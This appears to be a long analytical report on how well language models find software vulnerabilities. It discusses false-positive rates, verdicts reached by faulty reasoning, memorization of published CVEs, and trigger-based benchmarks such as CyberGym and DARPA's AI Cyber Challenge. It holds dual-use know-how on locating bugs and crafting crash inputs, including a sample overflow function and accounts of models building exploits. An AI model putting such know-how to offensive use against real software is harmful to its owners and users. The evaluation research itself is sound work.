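| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 458 |

SuperIntel's model had two more detections and four fewer false positives than OpenAI's Codex 5.3, a difference that could be chance. Its lead over most of the other models on false positives is too large to be chance. SuperIntel generated some of its training data from published CVEs, so its model may have had an advantage on public test functions.

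In the test, 71 of the 97 functions that Opus 4.7 reported were real vulnerabilities, a precision of 73%. But half of the test functions were vulnerable, and in real software the share is far smaller. If one function in 1,000 is vulnerable, the expected numbers of true and false reports are

1 × 0.910 ≈ 0.9 and 999 × 0.361 ≈ 361

About one report in 400 would identify a real bug. If an analyst needed 20 minutes per report, finding that bug would take about 120 hours. With SuperIntel's model, about one report in 115 would identify a real bug.

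A model that detects 91% of vulnerable functions would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or one safe function in 1,100, for half of its reports to be real. A test with 72 safe functions can't show that a model is this good. A model that flagged none of them could still plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 4%, or 40 false reports per 1,000 functions. A tester would need about 3,300 safe functions without a false report to show a rate of 0.09%.

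The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption. A model may raise fewer false alarms on the simple functions that make up much of a real program than on those in a benchmark. Recently repaired functions are probably harder to recognize as safe. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 71% of the flawed functions and 55% of the fixed ones. A model that can test its findings by running the program may also discard many false reports before anyone reads them.

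### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model can also be right that a function is vulnerable without having found the flaw. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that removes an entry from a cache. The function frees the entry's memory and then uses the entry's name in a log message, which is a use-after-free bug. A model correctly reported a use-after-free, but placed it several lines too early. It had relied on an out-of-date comment, which suggested that another function had already freed the entry, instead of on the code. A test that records only the verdict, or even the weakness type, would count this as a success, but a programmer who followed the model's explanation would change the wrong line.

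In a first audit, the Carnegie Mellon researchers gave four models 64 pairs of functions, each with one version containing a use-after-free bug and one patched version, and two security experts read every answer. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict 60% of the time and wrongly flagged 49% of the patched functions. These figures imply that, of the vulnerable functions, it flagged about 69% but identified the correct weakness type for only 16%. So roughly three quarters of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with a different weakness type from the official one. Some of those answers may have been defensible, since related CWE types overlap, but probably not most.

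The paper's abstract states that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The published results of the expert audit don't include this measurement. They show that, depending on the model, 19% to 34% of answers relied on claims the experts couldn't verify, such as assumptions about what an unseen function does. The closest figure to 60% is the 61% of Claude Sonnet 5's references to outside knowledge, such as CVE records, that the experts judged wrong. Those references appeared in 44% of its answers.

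The researchers also built an automatic audit covering five weakness types, including memory leaks and double frees. They had six models fill in a structured record listing the relevant variables, the operations that allocate, free or use memory, the path through the code, and the conclusion. A program then compared the record with the code and looked for contradictions, such as a "vulnerable" verdict after every check had passed. The program's main checks mostly use fixed rules, so a well-written explanation doesn't change their results.

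| Problem in the record | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invented variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Mismatched execution paths | 23% | 22% |
| Missing steps | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong changes of memory state | 39% | 39% |
| Conclusion at odds with the analysis | 64% | 59% |

The records for correct verdicts contained no fewer errors than the others. They should have contained fewer if careful analysis had led to those verdicts. A detailed explanation is therefore little reason to trust a verdict until someone has compared the explanation with the code. The result doesn't prove that the models reached their verdicts by luck, because a record can leave out an operation that has no bearing on the bug, and some contradictions may come from trouble with an unfamiliar form.

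Grading explanations can also reveal differences between models that don't show up in their verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk point to the OpenVul benchmark, which counted a pair as correct only if the model's explanation was sound. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22.5% of pairs right and Qwen3 4B got 7.5%, whereas large and small models often score about the same on verdicts alone.

### Overlap with training data

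A model can recognise a published bug and still misjudge the code. When Hu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the vulnerable and fixed versions of the kernel function `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, it cited CVE-2019-6974 and called both versions vulnerable.

Zibaeirad and Vieira looked for signs that memorization had raised scores on CWE-Trace. About 60% of the older CVEs also appear in at least one of the collections they used for fine-tuning, so they compared each fine-tuned model's gains on these CVEs with its gains on the rest. They found no consistent advantage on the overlapping CVEs. For example, after training on a collection called LineVul, Qwen3 4B improved by 33.2 points on the CVEs in its training data and by 36.0 points on the others.

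Their explanation is that a shared CVE number doesn't mean shared code. The collections tend to include every function that a fix touched, while CWE-Trace uses the code that contains the flaw. In all eight LineVul overlaps they checked, the flawed function was missing from the training portion, so the model had trained only on safe functions under each CVE number. They also found that about 30% of the overlapping samples had the wrong weakness type.

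They estimate that 84% of the 281 overlapping samples offered nothing useful to memorise, but their counts don't support this. They report 88 samples with the wrong weakness type and 49 from LineVul, which together make at most 137 samples, or 49%. A wrong weakness type also wouldn't stop a model from memorising that a function is vulnerable.

The models themselves may be a better explanation. Most of the fine-tuned variants had learned to give nearly the same answer to everything, and none could reliably tell flawed code from fixed code. Such a model is unlikely to benefit visibly from memory, even if its training data contained the exact function. The eight original models averaged 44.3% on the older samples and 44.7% on the 2025 ones, but this comparison is not very informative either, because models that do no better than chance on old bugs have no advantage to lose on new ones.

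The comparison also covers only the data used for fine-tuning. A much larger model's pretraining data may include the kernel's public change history. The absence of a memory effect in CWE-Trace is therefore weak evidence that stronger models, which can memorize more and make better use of it, do no better on bugs that were in their training data.

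## Testing whether a model is recalling known vulnerabilities

Published bugs are convenient for testing because the flaw in the code is already known. But a model may have read the answer during training, and recalling it would not help the model find a bug that nobody has written about. Testers can check for such recall in several ways, but each can miss it or raise a false alarm.

### What can leak

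| Leaked material | Tests it spoils most directly |
|---|---|
| A quiz question and its official answer | Multiple-choice quizzes |
| A CVE record, with its description, type and score | Questions about a CVE number, and tasks that ask for a weakness type or severity score |
| The commit (recorded code change) that fixed the bug | Verdicts on code, including vulnerable-patched pairs |
| A published analysis or trigger | Searches for the bug in an old version of the program, and tests that require a trigger |

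A leaked quiz question rarely helps with anything except the quiz. A CVE description is more widely useful because it often names the faulty function, which narrows down where in the code to look. A published trigger can help even a model that already has the description and the fix. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), models had to turn known flaws in operating-system kernels into working attacks. They succeeded in 37 of 495 attempts (7.5%) with only the description and the fix, and in 113 (22.8%) when they also had a published trigger. A model that remembered the trigger well would presumably have a similar advantage.

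Hiding the CVE number and description doesn't prevent recall. Suppose a tester gives a model the source code of ExampleHub 2.3 and asks for a vulnerability, without mentioning CVE-1900-1234. The product's name appears in the files, and the model was trained on a description of how versions before 2.4 copy a lamp name without checking its length. It can search for the function that handles names, open `set_name` and correctly explain the missing length check. The transcript would look like careful analysis, but the same model might find nothing in a product with no CVE record.

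*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 real CVEs that the researchers' employer, the security company AISLE, had found with its own AI system. The models weren't given the CVE number, description or fix, but they did receive the vulnerable files from well-known projects such as OpenSSL and curl. The best model found 65 of the 95 bugs in four attempts. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination, because the CVEs are public. The median model found 81% of the bugs in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, although the C projects include some of the most widely discussed software in security. This is weak evidence against recall as the main explanation, since C bugs may simply be harder to find.

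Names can also reveal an answer the model has never seen. Korda and Evron (2026) point out in *OpenAnt* that the Juliet Test Suite has more than 80,000 artificial test cases with file names that begin with labels such as `CWE89_SQL_Injection`. A model that sees the file name can answer without reading the code.

### Bugs from before and after the cutoff

If recall helps, a model should do better on material from before its knowledge cutoff than on later material. Alam and colleagues made this comparison for CTIBench's attribution task, in which a model names the group behind an attack. GPT-4 was right on 18 of the 31 reports from before its cutoff (58%) and on 8 of the 19 from after it (42%). The standard error of the difference is

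√(0.58 × 0.42 / 31 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 19) ≈ 0.14

The drop is 16 points, with a standard error of 14. Recall may have helped GPT-4, but luck could easily explain the drop. A test would need about 150 reports on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of this size.

Every model except Llama 3 8B did better on the older reports when plausible answers count as well as correct ones, and Alam and colleagues conclude from this that memorization plays some role in the task. When only correct answers count, Gemini 1.5 did better on the newer reports, 42% to 35%. All five models read the same 50 reports, so a chance difference in difficulty between the older and newer ones could affect all of them. On the task of listing attack techniques, GPT-4's F1 was 0.65 before the cutoff and 0.62 after it, while Gemini's rose from 0.44 to 0.53.

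For the weakness-type task, the researchers compared CVE descriptions from 2024, after all five models' training cutoffs, with descriptions from 2021. Four of the five models did slightly worse on the 2021 descriptions. Recall is less useful in this task because the prompt includes the description. It would help most on ambiguous items such as the SonicWall one, because the published record gives the official answer.

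Two later studies made the same comparison for tests that require a trigger. *CyberGym* (2025) gave models a program's source code and a short description of a bug, and *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested a system that reproduces known bugs in the Linux kernel. The table's last column gives the change in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets.

| Test | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change |
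|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | +0.6 (3.6) |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | −4.1 (2.1) |
| CyberGym, GPT-5 | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | +0.2 (2.6) |
| Patch-to-PoC, medium setting | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | −3.0 (10.1) |
| Patch-to-PoC, highest setting | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | −6.2 (10.1) |

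Both papers conclude that the cutoff made no clear difference, but a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a large effect. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about two fifths, and the data are compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of eight percentage points. An eight-point drop would mean that most of its earlier successes depended on recall. Another CyberGym result makes that less likely. When GPT-4.1 got no description, the condition in which recall could help most, it triggered 3.5% of the bugs overall and the same share of the newer ones (5 of 142).

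The newest models are the hardest to test this way because few bugs are more recent than their training data. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* includes only three CVEs from after the cutoff, and they differ in platform and difficulty, so it sensibly does not compare rates before and after the cutoff.

### JavaVulBench and splits by date

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) builds the cutoff check into a benchmark of about 30,600 Java functions from 1,740 CVEs and more than 700 projects. For each model, it labels a CVE "risky" if it was published before the model's cutoff and "clean" if it was published after. One test set contains 12,139 functions linked to CVEs published from July 2023 onwards. About 12% of these are risky for GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023, and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4, whose cutoff is March 2025.

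By those dates, every description in CTIBench's weakness-type task could have been in Claude Sonnet 4's training data. Using descriptions from 2024 was a good safeguard against recall for the models that Alam and colleagues tested, but not for a model trained on text from 2025. Such a model's training data may also include CTIBench itself or training sets that other developers built from it.

Szolnoki and Antal tested eight models on a sample of 200 functions and compared each model's F1 on the whole sample with its F1 on the clean part. If recall strongly influenced the results, the clean scores should be lower. For six models they were higher, including GPT-4o (0.49 to 0.53) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.44 to 0.48). DeepSeek-V3's score fell slightly, and CodeLlama's didn't change. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the risky CVEs are harder.

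A difference in the share of vulnerable functions could also explain the gains. A model that always answers "vulnerable" gets an F1 of 2*s*/(1 + *s*) when a share *s* of the functions is vulnerable. That is 0.29 if the share is 17%, as in the full dataset, and 0.33 if it is 20%. So a slightly higher share in the clean part could raise F1 by four points, as much as GPT-4o gained. Also, "clean" is based on the date of the CVE record, which may be later than the first public trace of the bug.

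The benchmark also shows how fine-tuning can leak information. If a developer splits a dataset randomly into training and test sets, functions from the same project, or even the same repair, can end up in both. Splitting by project prevents this, while splitting by date means the model is trained on older CVEs and tested on newer ones. The table shows F1 for four small models that Szolnoki and Antal fine-tuned.

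| Model | Random split | Split by project | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| CodeBERT | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Some of these drops come from the difficulty of unfamiliar projects rather than the loss of leaked answers. Even so, a score from a random split is weak evidence of how a model will do on a new program. DeepSeek-Coder lost almost none of its score when the data was split by date but nearly all of it when the data was split by project, possibly because a project can have CVEs from before and after the cutoff date. A split by date therefore doesn't stop a model from using what it learned about that project.

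Some researchers still split their data at random. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report an accuracy of 72% for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on functions in seven programming languages. They removed comments from the code because comments can mention the vulnerability, but they divided the functions at random. Their data contain 30,987 patches for 4,466 CVEs, or about seven per CVE, so related functions could easily end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by date would reduce leakage from fine-tuning but would do little about leakage from pretraining, because the CVEs date from 2016 to 2023 and GPT-4o's cutoff is October 2023.

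### Later bugs can be easier or harder

A before-and-after comparison is valid only if the two groups of bugs are otherwise alike. In heavily tested software, people may find the easy bugs first, which would make later bugs harder and cause a drop in scores even if the model recalled nothing. Later bugs in new code that few people have examined could instead be easier and hide a real drop. A test built from fully detailed NVD records would also contain a different mix of bugs now that NIST gives priority to some records.

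Testers can check for some of these differences. *Patch-to-PoC* reports that race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events and are hard to reproduce, made up 24.1% of the bugs before the cutoff and 23.8% of those after it.

An earlier model can help account for unmeasured differences between older and newer bugs. Suppose a new model finds 50% of the older bugs and 35% of the newer ones. An earlier model, with a training cutoff before both groups, finds 30% and 25%. Its training data can't include either group, so its 5-point drop is an estimate of the difference in difficulty. The new model's drop is 15 points, which leaves 10 that recall might explain. With 100 bugs in each group, however, the standard error of that 10-point estimate is about 9 points, so a convincing result would take several hundred bugs. The method also assumes that the harder bugs lower both models' scores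 by the same number of points, which may not be true if one model is much stronger.

### Asking the model what it remembers

A more direct check is to give the model a CVE number and ask for the details. In CTIARENA, even the best model could name the weakness type for only about a quarter of CVE numbers. That model dated from 2025, though, and stronger models may remember more.

A vulnerability's full description is harder to reproduce than its weakness type. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE numbers between April and June 2024. One evaluator compared its descriptions with the real ones and judged 95 totally different, 3 quite different and 2 somewhat different. ChatGPT also wrote equally believable descriptions for 97 of 100 invented CVE numbers. Testers therefore have to compare a model's answer with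 the real record, because a confident, detailed answer doesn't show that the model remembers it.

*MoRSE* (Simoni, Saracino and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a mistake. CVE-2017-5162 is a flaw in an electricity meter that lets people change its settings remotely without logging in. GPT-4 described it as a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi chips and part of the well-known Broadpwn attack. A model may remember famous vulnerabilities much better than obscure ones, so a failure on one CVE is weak evidence about how well it remembers the others in a test.

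A model that can't recite a record from its CVE number might still recall the bug from a description or a piece of code, since the number is an arbitrary label. When Abdullah and colleagues gave ChatGPT the text of the 100 real advisories, it supplied the right CVE number for 94 of them. If ChatGPT did this from memory, it had memorized far more than the first experiment suggested. But the paper's sample advisory includes the CVE number, and the researchers don't report whether they removed it or whether ChatGPT could search the web.

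Hiding a vulnerability's CVE number may not stop a model from recalling it, because the model could recognise the rest of the description. *From Description to Score* (2025) removed CVE numbers before asking models for severity scores, but acknowledges that the models may still have seen some of the records.

Models can also rely on whatever text the tester supplies. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) asked models about 500 CVEs, pairing each question with text about a different CVE. The models often accepted the wrong text. This suggests that they didn't recognise the individual CVEs, although they might have remembered a CVE and still followed the supplied text.

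In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models had memorised code and its change history. For each of 100 commits from PrimeVul, the collection of vulnerable-patched pairs, they gave the models the project's name, the commit's identifier and the first half of its message. No model completed any of the messages, even when the researchers accepted answers that shared 75% of their words with the original. The models also failed to complete any of 100 functions from their first halves. Zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the models had memorised this material verbatim rarely, if at all. But reciting a function is much harder than recognising it, and a model, like a person, might remember that a certain function once had an overflow without being able to write it out.

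### Searching the training data

When developers publish their training data, testers can search it for the test items. An exact match is strong evidence of contamination, as with the CTIBench items in Primus-Reasoning. But exact matching can miss translated or reworded copies, and looser matching, or matching by CVE number alone, can raise false alarms.

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish their training data, so researchers search substitutes. Evertz and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the projects in PrimeVul and found no matches. They used the snapshots that OpenAI listed for GPT-3 (2020). Later models learned from newer and different collections, including large amounts of source code, so the search is weak evidence about whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 saw the same commits.

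### Renaming and rewriting the code

A tester can disguise a known bug by changing its names. Here is the lamp-name function again, with the same behaviour and the same flaw:

```c
void f1(const unsigned char *a) {
    char b[16];
    unsigned char c = a[0];
    memcpy(b, a + 1, c);
    f2(b, c);
}
```

The rewrite removes the name `set_name`, which a model may have relied on, but analysing the code still shows that nothing limits `c` to 16. If a model's score falls on many such rewrites, recall is one possible reason.

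The renaming has to be consistent. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), which concerns making machine-recovered code readable, distinguishes two procedures. In one, every occurrence of a name gets the same replacement, so the program stays the same. In the other, each occurrence gets its own random replacement. A variable holding a length might become `c` on one line and `a` on the next, so the code no longer shows that a value set in one place is used in another. A drop in score after this scrambling isn't evidence of recall, because the model no longer has a working program to analyse. According to the paper, the choice of procedure can decide whether an experiment finds any effect.

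A model may score lower on correctly rewritten code for reasons other than memorization. The rewrite may remove names that explain what the code does, which would also slow down a human reviewer. Some models are also unstable. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied 16 kinds of harmless change to functions from a standard test set, including changes to spacing, comments and code that never runs. Two older models changed their predictions in 49% of cases. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies with similar results and interprets them as a lack of robustness, not as evidence of memorization.

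Instability should affect familiar and unfamiliar code alike, whereas recall should matter more for familiar code. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) uses this difference. The researchers asked seven models to repair more than 1,000 bugs and more than 1,000 rewritten versions, with ten attempts at each. They then checked whether the drop in success was related to how predictable each model found the original code. For a passage of *n* tokens, a common measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

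−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

It is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the actual tokens. A larger drop on such code would suggest recall, though very ordinary code is also easy to predict.

*SrDetection* (2026) describes a similar method for detecting leaked code, which compares each sample with renamed variants. A leaked original should stand out from its variants, which do the same thing but can't have been in the training data. A simpler control for bug finding is to rewrite new, unpublished code in the same way. If scores fall by 10 points on published bugs and by 8 on the new code, probably at most a small part of the 10-point drop comes from recall.

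Renaming can also fail to hide a bug, because the message format, unusual constants and order of operations may still identify ExampleHub even after every name has been changed. A score that holds up after light rewriting is therefore some evidence that the model isn't relying on recall, but it isn't conclusive.

### Moving or removing the flaw

Suppose ExampleHub has a second function, `set_room`, that is nearly identical to `set_name` but checks the length properly. A tester can fix the check in `set_name`, break the one in `set_room`, and see whether the model now reports the flaw in `set_room`.

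| Version the model sees | Answer from analysing the code | Answer from recalling the CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Flaw in `set_name` | Flaw in `set_name` |
| Check added to `set_name` | No flaw in either function | Flaw in `set_name` |
| Check added to `set_name` and removed from `set_room` | Flaw in `set_room` | Flaw in `set_name` |

Only results on the altered versions can distinguish between the two explanations. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the last column when it cited the old CVE for the repaired version of `kvm_ioctl_create_device`. However, a model may use both memory and analysis. It might recall the old bug, look for it, find that the check is now present, and then search elsewhere.

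*CWE-bench* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale, with 250 tasks in which testers put flaws into real open-source programs. The researchers keep 150 of the tasks private, so no fix for those flaws is public. Memory can still help if the original program is public. A model that remembers `set_room` well could notice that a line is missing, an advantage it would not have with a naturally occurring bug. Testing on recently written or private programs avoids this problem.

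Fixed versions also help check whether a seemingly new bug reported by a model is already known. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran each successful attack on Android apps against builds with and without the fix for a known vulnerability. An attack that works only on the unpatched build depends on that vulnerability. This shows which bug the model used, but not whether the model remembered it or found it independently.

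### Why the measured effect varies

Contamination always makes a good score weaker evidence of ability, but its measured effect ranges from large to none. The largest effects appear when researchers deliberately leak the answers. Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on three collections of vulnerable and safe functions, and added between 20% and 100% of the test items to the training data. Leaking 20% raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the share leaked.

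A simple model explains the pattern. If a share *λ* of the test items has leaked, and the model's accuracy is *m* on leaked items and *a* on the others, then

observed score = (1 − *λ*)*a* + *λm*, so the gain is *λ*(*m* − *a*)

F1 isn't exactly an average over items, but the formula is close enough for a rough estimate. With *λ* = 0.2, a gain of 0.08 to 0.11 means that leaking an item improved performance on it by about 0.40 to 0.55. That is a very large effect, and the conditions favoured it because the model saw the exact function with the correct label and went through its training data ten times.

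Outside controlled experiments, *m* − *a* can be much smaller. A commit that appears once among trillions of training tokens may have little effect on the model, and it isn't labelled as vulnerable. Weak models may also be unable to use what they have seen, which could explain why Zibaeirad and Vieira found no effect in CWE-Trace. Remembering a bug helps less when the prompt already contains the CVE description. For many bugs, no working trigger was ever published, so a model has to construct one even if it remembers the flaw.

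Hu and colleagues also found no significant difference in reasoning errors when they added CVEs from after their models' training date, which suggests that contamination didn't cause the errors. The result is weaker evidence about whether contamination produced some of the correct verdicts, since a model can output a memorized verdict with faulty reasoning.

Leakage is most likely to have a large effect when the test is old and popular, the answer is short, and the developer has fine-tuned the model on closely related material. Korda and Evron cite an analysis of software engineering benchmarks in which models passed leaked items up to 4.9 times as often as others, although the leaked items may also be easier. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences and judged that 47 had definite, partial or likely data leakage. Only 10 of the 47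 discussed it.

The reassuring results mostly concern small models or models from 2025 and earlier. A stronger model can probably remember more published bugs and is better at matching a half-remembered description to the right lines of code. Its high score on old CVEs with the original names intact should count for little until the tester has also tried later bugs or altered code. Testing on previously unreported bugs avoids the problem entirely, since there are no reports to remember.

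## Tests that require an input that triggers the bug

If a model supplies an input meant to trigger the bug, a grader can run the program on that input and see what happens, instead of having to decide whether to believe the model's verdict on the code. For the lamp-name bug, the grader would send the model's rename message to ExampleHub 2.3, which has the flaw, and to version 2.4, which has the length check.

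The grader builds both versions with a sanitizer, the name for added checks like those that halt a program at its first illegal write. There are four possible outcomes:

| Version 2.3 | Version 2.4 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with an error | Runs normally | The input triggers the bug that the fix removed, and the model succeeds |
| Stops with an error | Stops with an error | The input triggers a different bug, or the fix is incomplete |
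| Runs normally | Runs normally | The input triggers nothing that the sanitizer can detect |
| Runs normally | Stops with an error | The newer version has a bug that the older one lacked |

A model that calls everything vulnerable scores zero on such a test. A model is also unlikely to trigger a bug by luck in well-tested software. *CyberGym* cites a study in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability.

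The method covers only flaws that a sanitizer can detect. If ExampleHub let strangers change its settings without logging in, it would break no memory rule and would run normally during the attack. Testers have to write a separate check for each flaw of this kind, which limits how many flaws a test can include. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes such checks for 40 flaws that had earned their finders rewards of $10 to $30,485.

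### CyberGym

CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, mostly written in C or C++. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has run fuzzers on popular open-source software since 2016. For each bug, OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that caused the crash and later checks whether the crash still happens. CyberGym searched the final day of changes for the one that stopped the crash, to get the code from before and after the fix. It then used GPT-4.1 to turn the programmers' note about that change into a short description of the bug.

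The median program has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven lines. Since fuzzers found all of these bugs, the test includes none that could be found only by careful reading.

The test has four levels, and the model gets more help at each one. The last column shows what it would receive for the lamp-name bug.

| Level | Added information | Lamp-name example |
|---|---|---|
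| 0 | Source code from before the fix | ExampleHub 2.3 |
| 1 | Description of the bug | "`set_name` copies a name without checking its length" |
| 2 | Crash report from a known trigger, with functions and line numbers | "Illegal write in `set_name`, at the `memcpy`" |
| 3 | The fix and the fixed source code | The added length check |

Most published scores are for level 1, where the description largely spares the model the first two steps of finding a bug, choosing where to look and forming a hypothesis. The model still has to work out how an input reaches the flaw, build that input and confirm the crash. The task is to reproduce a known bug, which takes skill. According to research cited in the CyberGym paper, human experts need about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report.

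In one example, the description of a bug in the image program GraphicsMagick named the faulty function and said which part of an image file had to be too short. GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function's name, found a sample file in the right format and based its own file on it. Its first file didn't cause a crash, but a slightly changed version did. The model had to work out how to trigger the crash, but it didn't have to find the faulty function among thousands of others.

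In the first results, from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the bugs. On a sample of 300, GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with extended reasoning, so a score can nearly triple without a change of model. Scores have since risen quickly. On *CyberGym*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 51% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 67%, with one attempt per task. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, according to Sina's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026). Several companies have since claimed more than 90%.

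With 1,507 tasks, the standard error at a score of 85% is about 0.9 points, so a five-point lead is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone. But differences in harness, budget and number of attempts could easily account for it, and some tasks are faulty. depthfirst argues that the gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than useful skill. The company sells security products and is developing its own tests, but its argument is reasonable for any fixed, public set of tasks.

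### Scores without a description

At level 0, the model has only the code, and GPT-4.1's success rate fell to 3.5%, from 9.4% at level 1. Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which gives credit only for the bug that OSS-Fuzz recorded. If the model finds a different bug that the fix doesn't affect, it fails the task.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, separates these two outcomes. It gives models the code and build tools for 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects. The model has to find a bug, trigger it and write a fix that passes the project's own tests. The grader checks whether the fix also stops the recorded trigger, which would suggest that the model found the recorded bug. Each run had a 90-minute limit and, except in the last row, a $10 limit.

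| Model | Triggered any crash | Also wrote a working fix | Fix also stopped the recorded trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Opus 4.6 reproduced 67% of CyberGym's bugs when given a description of each, but here it found and fixed the recorded bug in at most 26% of tasks. Most of the drop probably comes from not knowing which bug to look for, although the two sets of tasks also differ. Requiring a fix explains little of the gap, because the model fixed nearly every crash it caused.

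The 26% is too low for someone who wants a bug finder, since any real bug is worth having. Shi and colleagues count every crash with a working fix as a success, which would give Opus 4.6 a score of 63%. That may be too high, because these are old versions of public programs and a different bug may be just as well known as the recorded one. The benchmark also averages more than six tasks per project, so a bug present in several versions could count several times. The per-task rates don't show how many distinct bugs a model found.

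In the paper's account of successful runs, the agent begins by searching the vulnerability's description for keywords, although this setting is supposed to withhold the description. The account may be about a different set-up, but if the models did see the descriptions, the scores would overstate their ability to find bugs unaided.

Results also depend heavily on the spending limit. Lifting it raised the share of tasks in which Opus 4.6 triggered a crash from 40% to 66%. With the limit in place, GPT-5.4 looked far better at finding crashes, but much of its lead came from Opus costing more per token and reaching the limit. Buyers should compare models at the price they expect to pay.

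### Planted bugs and the AI Cyber Challenge

A tester who puts a new flaw into a program knows where it is, and there is no public record of it that a model could have memorized. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used planted bugs in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Seven teams reached the final, which ended in August 2025. Each had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

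According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of the final chose 24 open-source projects and wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past bugs. The scored tasks contained 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. In 16 tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in the program. In the other 32, the systems received a specific set of code changes to examine. Eight of those 32 tasks contained no planted flaw, so the teams could find only real bugs in them.

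Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA describes the repairs as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found. The teams also found real, unplanted bugs. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in 10 projects.

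The 86% is a combined result for seven systems that each used language models alongside fuzzers and other tools. To see how much the conventional tools could do without language models, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs, for up to six hours per entry point in each of three runs. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow more complicated rules.

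The better evidence for language models comes from the 29 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, of which the teams found 22. Some required an input in a complicated file format, and others required one that would still cause harm after the program had decoded or decompressed it. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with most of this advantage, because few teams had added much else to their fuzzers. But 15 of the 22 were in tasks that pointed to a set of code changes. The sets that contained a planted flaw were at most about 1,400 lines long, which is far less code to search than ExampleHub's 200,000 lines.

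The final ranking is a poor measure of bug finding because teams earned up to six points for a repair but at most two for a trigger, and several systems broke down during the six days of the final. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for triggers but came sixth overall, largely because it lost most of its repair points to a software error.

### How far planted bugs resemble natural ones

Some of the competition's flaws were plainly artificial. Zhang and colleagues describe several as backdoors in the style of capture-the-flag exercises, marked by the word "flag" in the code, a label that real bugs rarely carry.

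A model that finds 86% of planted bugs could still find a much smaller share of natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs and found planted bugs significantly easier to find than natural ones, even after methods for inserting them had improved. The two kinds also tended to lie in different places relative to the code that fuzzers reach most easily. This evidence is indirect, because software inserted those bugs while people wrote the competition's flaws, and a language model may find different bugs easy than a fuzzer does.

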